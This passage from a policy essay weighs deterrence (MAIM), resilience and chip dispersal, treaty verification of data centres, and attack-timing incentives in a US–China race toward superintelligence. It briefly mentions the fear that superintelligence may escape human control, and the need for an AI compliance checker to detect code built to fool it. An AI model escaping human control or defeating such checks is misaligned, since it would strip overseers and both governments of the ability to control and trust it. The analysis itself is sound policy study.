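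He thinks this is feasible because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. A model might transform programming long before it helped much with biology, and factories would still need time to build whatever it designed. No single moment would then give one country complete control. If progress were much more sudden, promises between rivals would be under greater strain, but resilient systems would still help.

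In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller also draw on developments that made the Cold War more stable. Their strategy would address an attack on American AI by making the industry more resilient, and a rival's use of a lead by developing ways to counter its rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or limit its pace.

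This is much closer to the Scowcroft Commission's thinking than MAIM is. It also gives up something MAIM's supporters want, because nobody can use force to slow down a project that can't be sabotaged. People who think the main danger is a war between the United States and China have good reason to prefer resilience, but those who think superintelligence itself is likely to escape human control may accept a greater risk of conflict in return for more time.

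Parity still has a place in Mazarr's plan. Each government would need to know whether it was falling decisively behind, so the scores and time lags used to compare national AI capabilities would remain useful as warning signs, but not as targets.

### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and his co-authors think satellites could easily spot a government project to build superintelligence in the desert. Inspectors could also look at the size of a site's buildings, power supply and cooling equipment. A treaty could use those facts to limit the share of a country's computing power at any one site. Smaller sites would be harder to distinguish from ordinary data centres, so spreading chips out would make them harder to count reliably, as it did with mobile missiles.

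Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI system could examine a site's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, which would protect company and military secrets. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the system, including its ability to detect code designed to fool it.

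Some promises would be almost impossible to check. An inspector can confirm that a copy of a model exists but can't prove that there are no others. A promise not to sabotage foreign data centres depends on intentions, and the software for an attack can be stored on an ordinary computer.

Delaney thinks good verification could make cooperation much more stable, because without it each side has reason to break an agreement before the other does. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race during development but adds instability in the final "breakout" stage, when one competitor may be close to deploying AGI.

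Whether a government could respond in time to another's cheating depends on how quickly the cheater could finish. If inspectors visited every three months, a breakout that took a year would leave time to respond, but one that took two months might be finished between visits. An estimate of how long a breakout would take may therefore be more useful than a count of sites, but it depends on future improvements in training that nobody can inspect in advance.

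### Would dispersal calm a rival?

The case for dispersal is that if an attack would probably fail, a government has less reason to try it and its rival has less reason to fear one. But dispersal could also free the leader to race ahead, because the follower would lose its way of stopping a dangerous project. Delaney estimates only about a one in four chance that MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more, so this check may not have worked anyway.

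It matters which attacks a project can resist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM-style deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks and be dangerously unstable. A country that improved its cybersecurity but left its chips in a few exposed buildings could push a frightened rival towards a missile attack. Dispersing the chips as well would make such an attack less useful, though the rival might still consider a wider war.

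Timing could matter even more. Return to the example in which disaster would cost 100, war would cost 30, and an attack on exposed data centres would have an 80 percent chance of success. Suppose a government thinks the chance of disaster is 50 percent but expects to know for certain in a year. Its expected costs are:

| | Attack now | Wait for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres stay exposed | 40 | 25 |
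| Data centres are exposed now but protected within a year | 40 | 50 |
| Data centres are already protected | 70 | 50 |

In the second and third rows, protection reduces an attack's chance of success to 20 percent. If the rival's data centres stay exposed, the government does better to wait, because it can still attack later if the danger turns out to be real. If they are already protected, it also waits, because an attack would probably fail. But if it learns that the rival is about to protect them, it does better to attack at once, before the chance of success falls.

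The figures are invented, but anyone who wants to move from MAIM to resilience faces this problem. Dispersal could make both countries safer once it is complete, but could make an attack more likely in the meantime. A buried data centre would take several years longer to build than an ordinary one, and a rival could probably watch the construction by satellite from the start.
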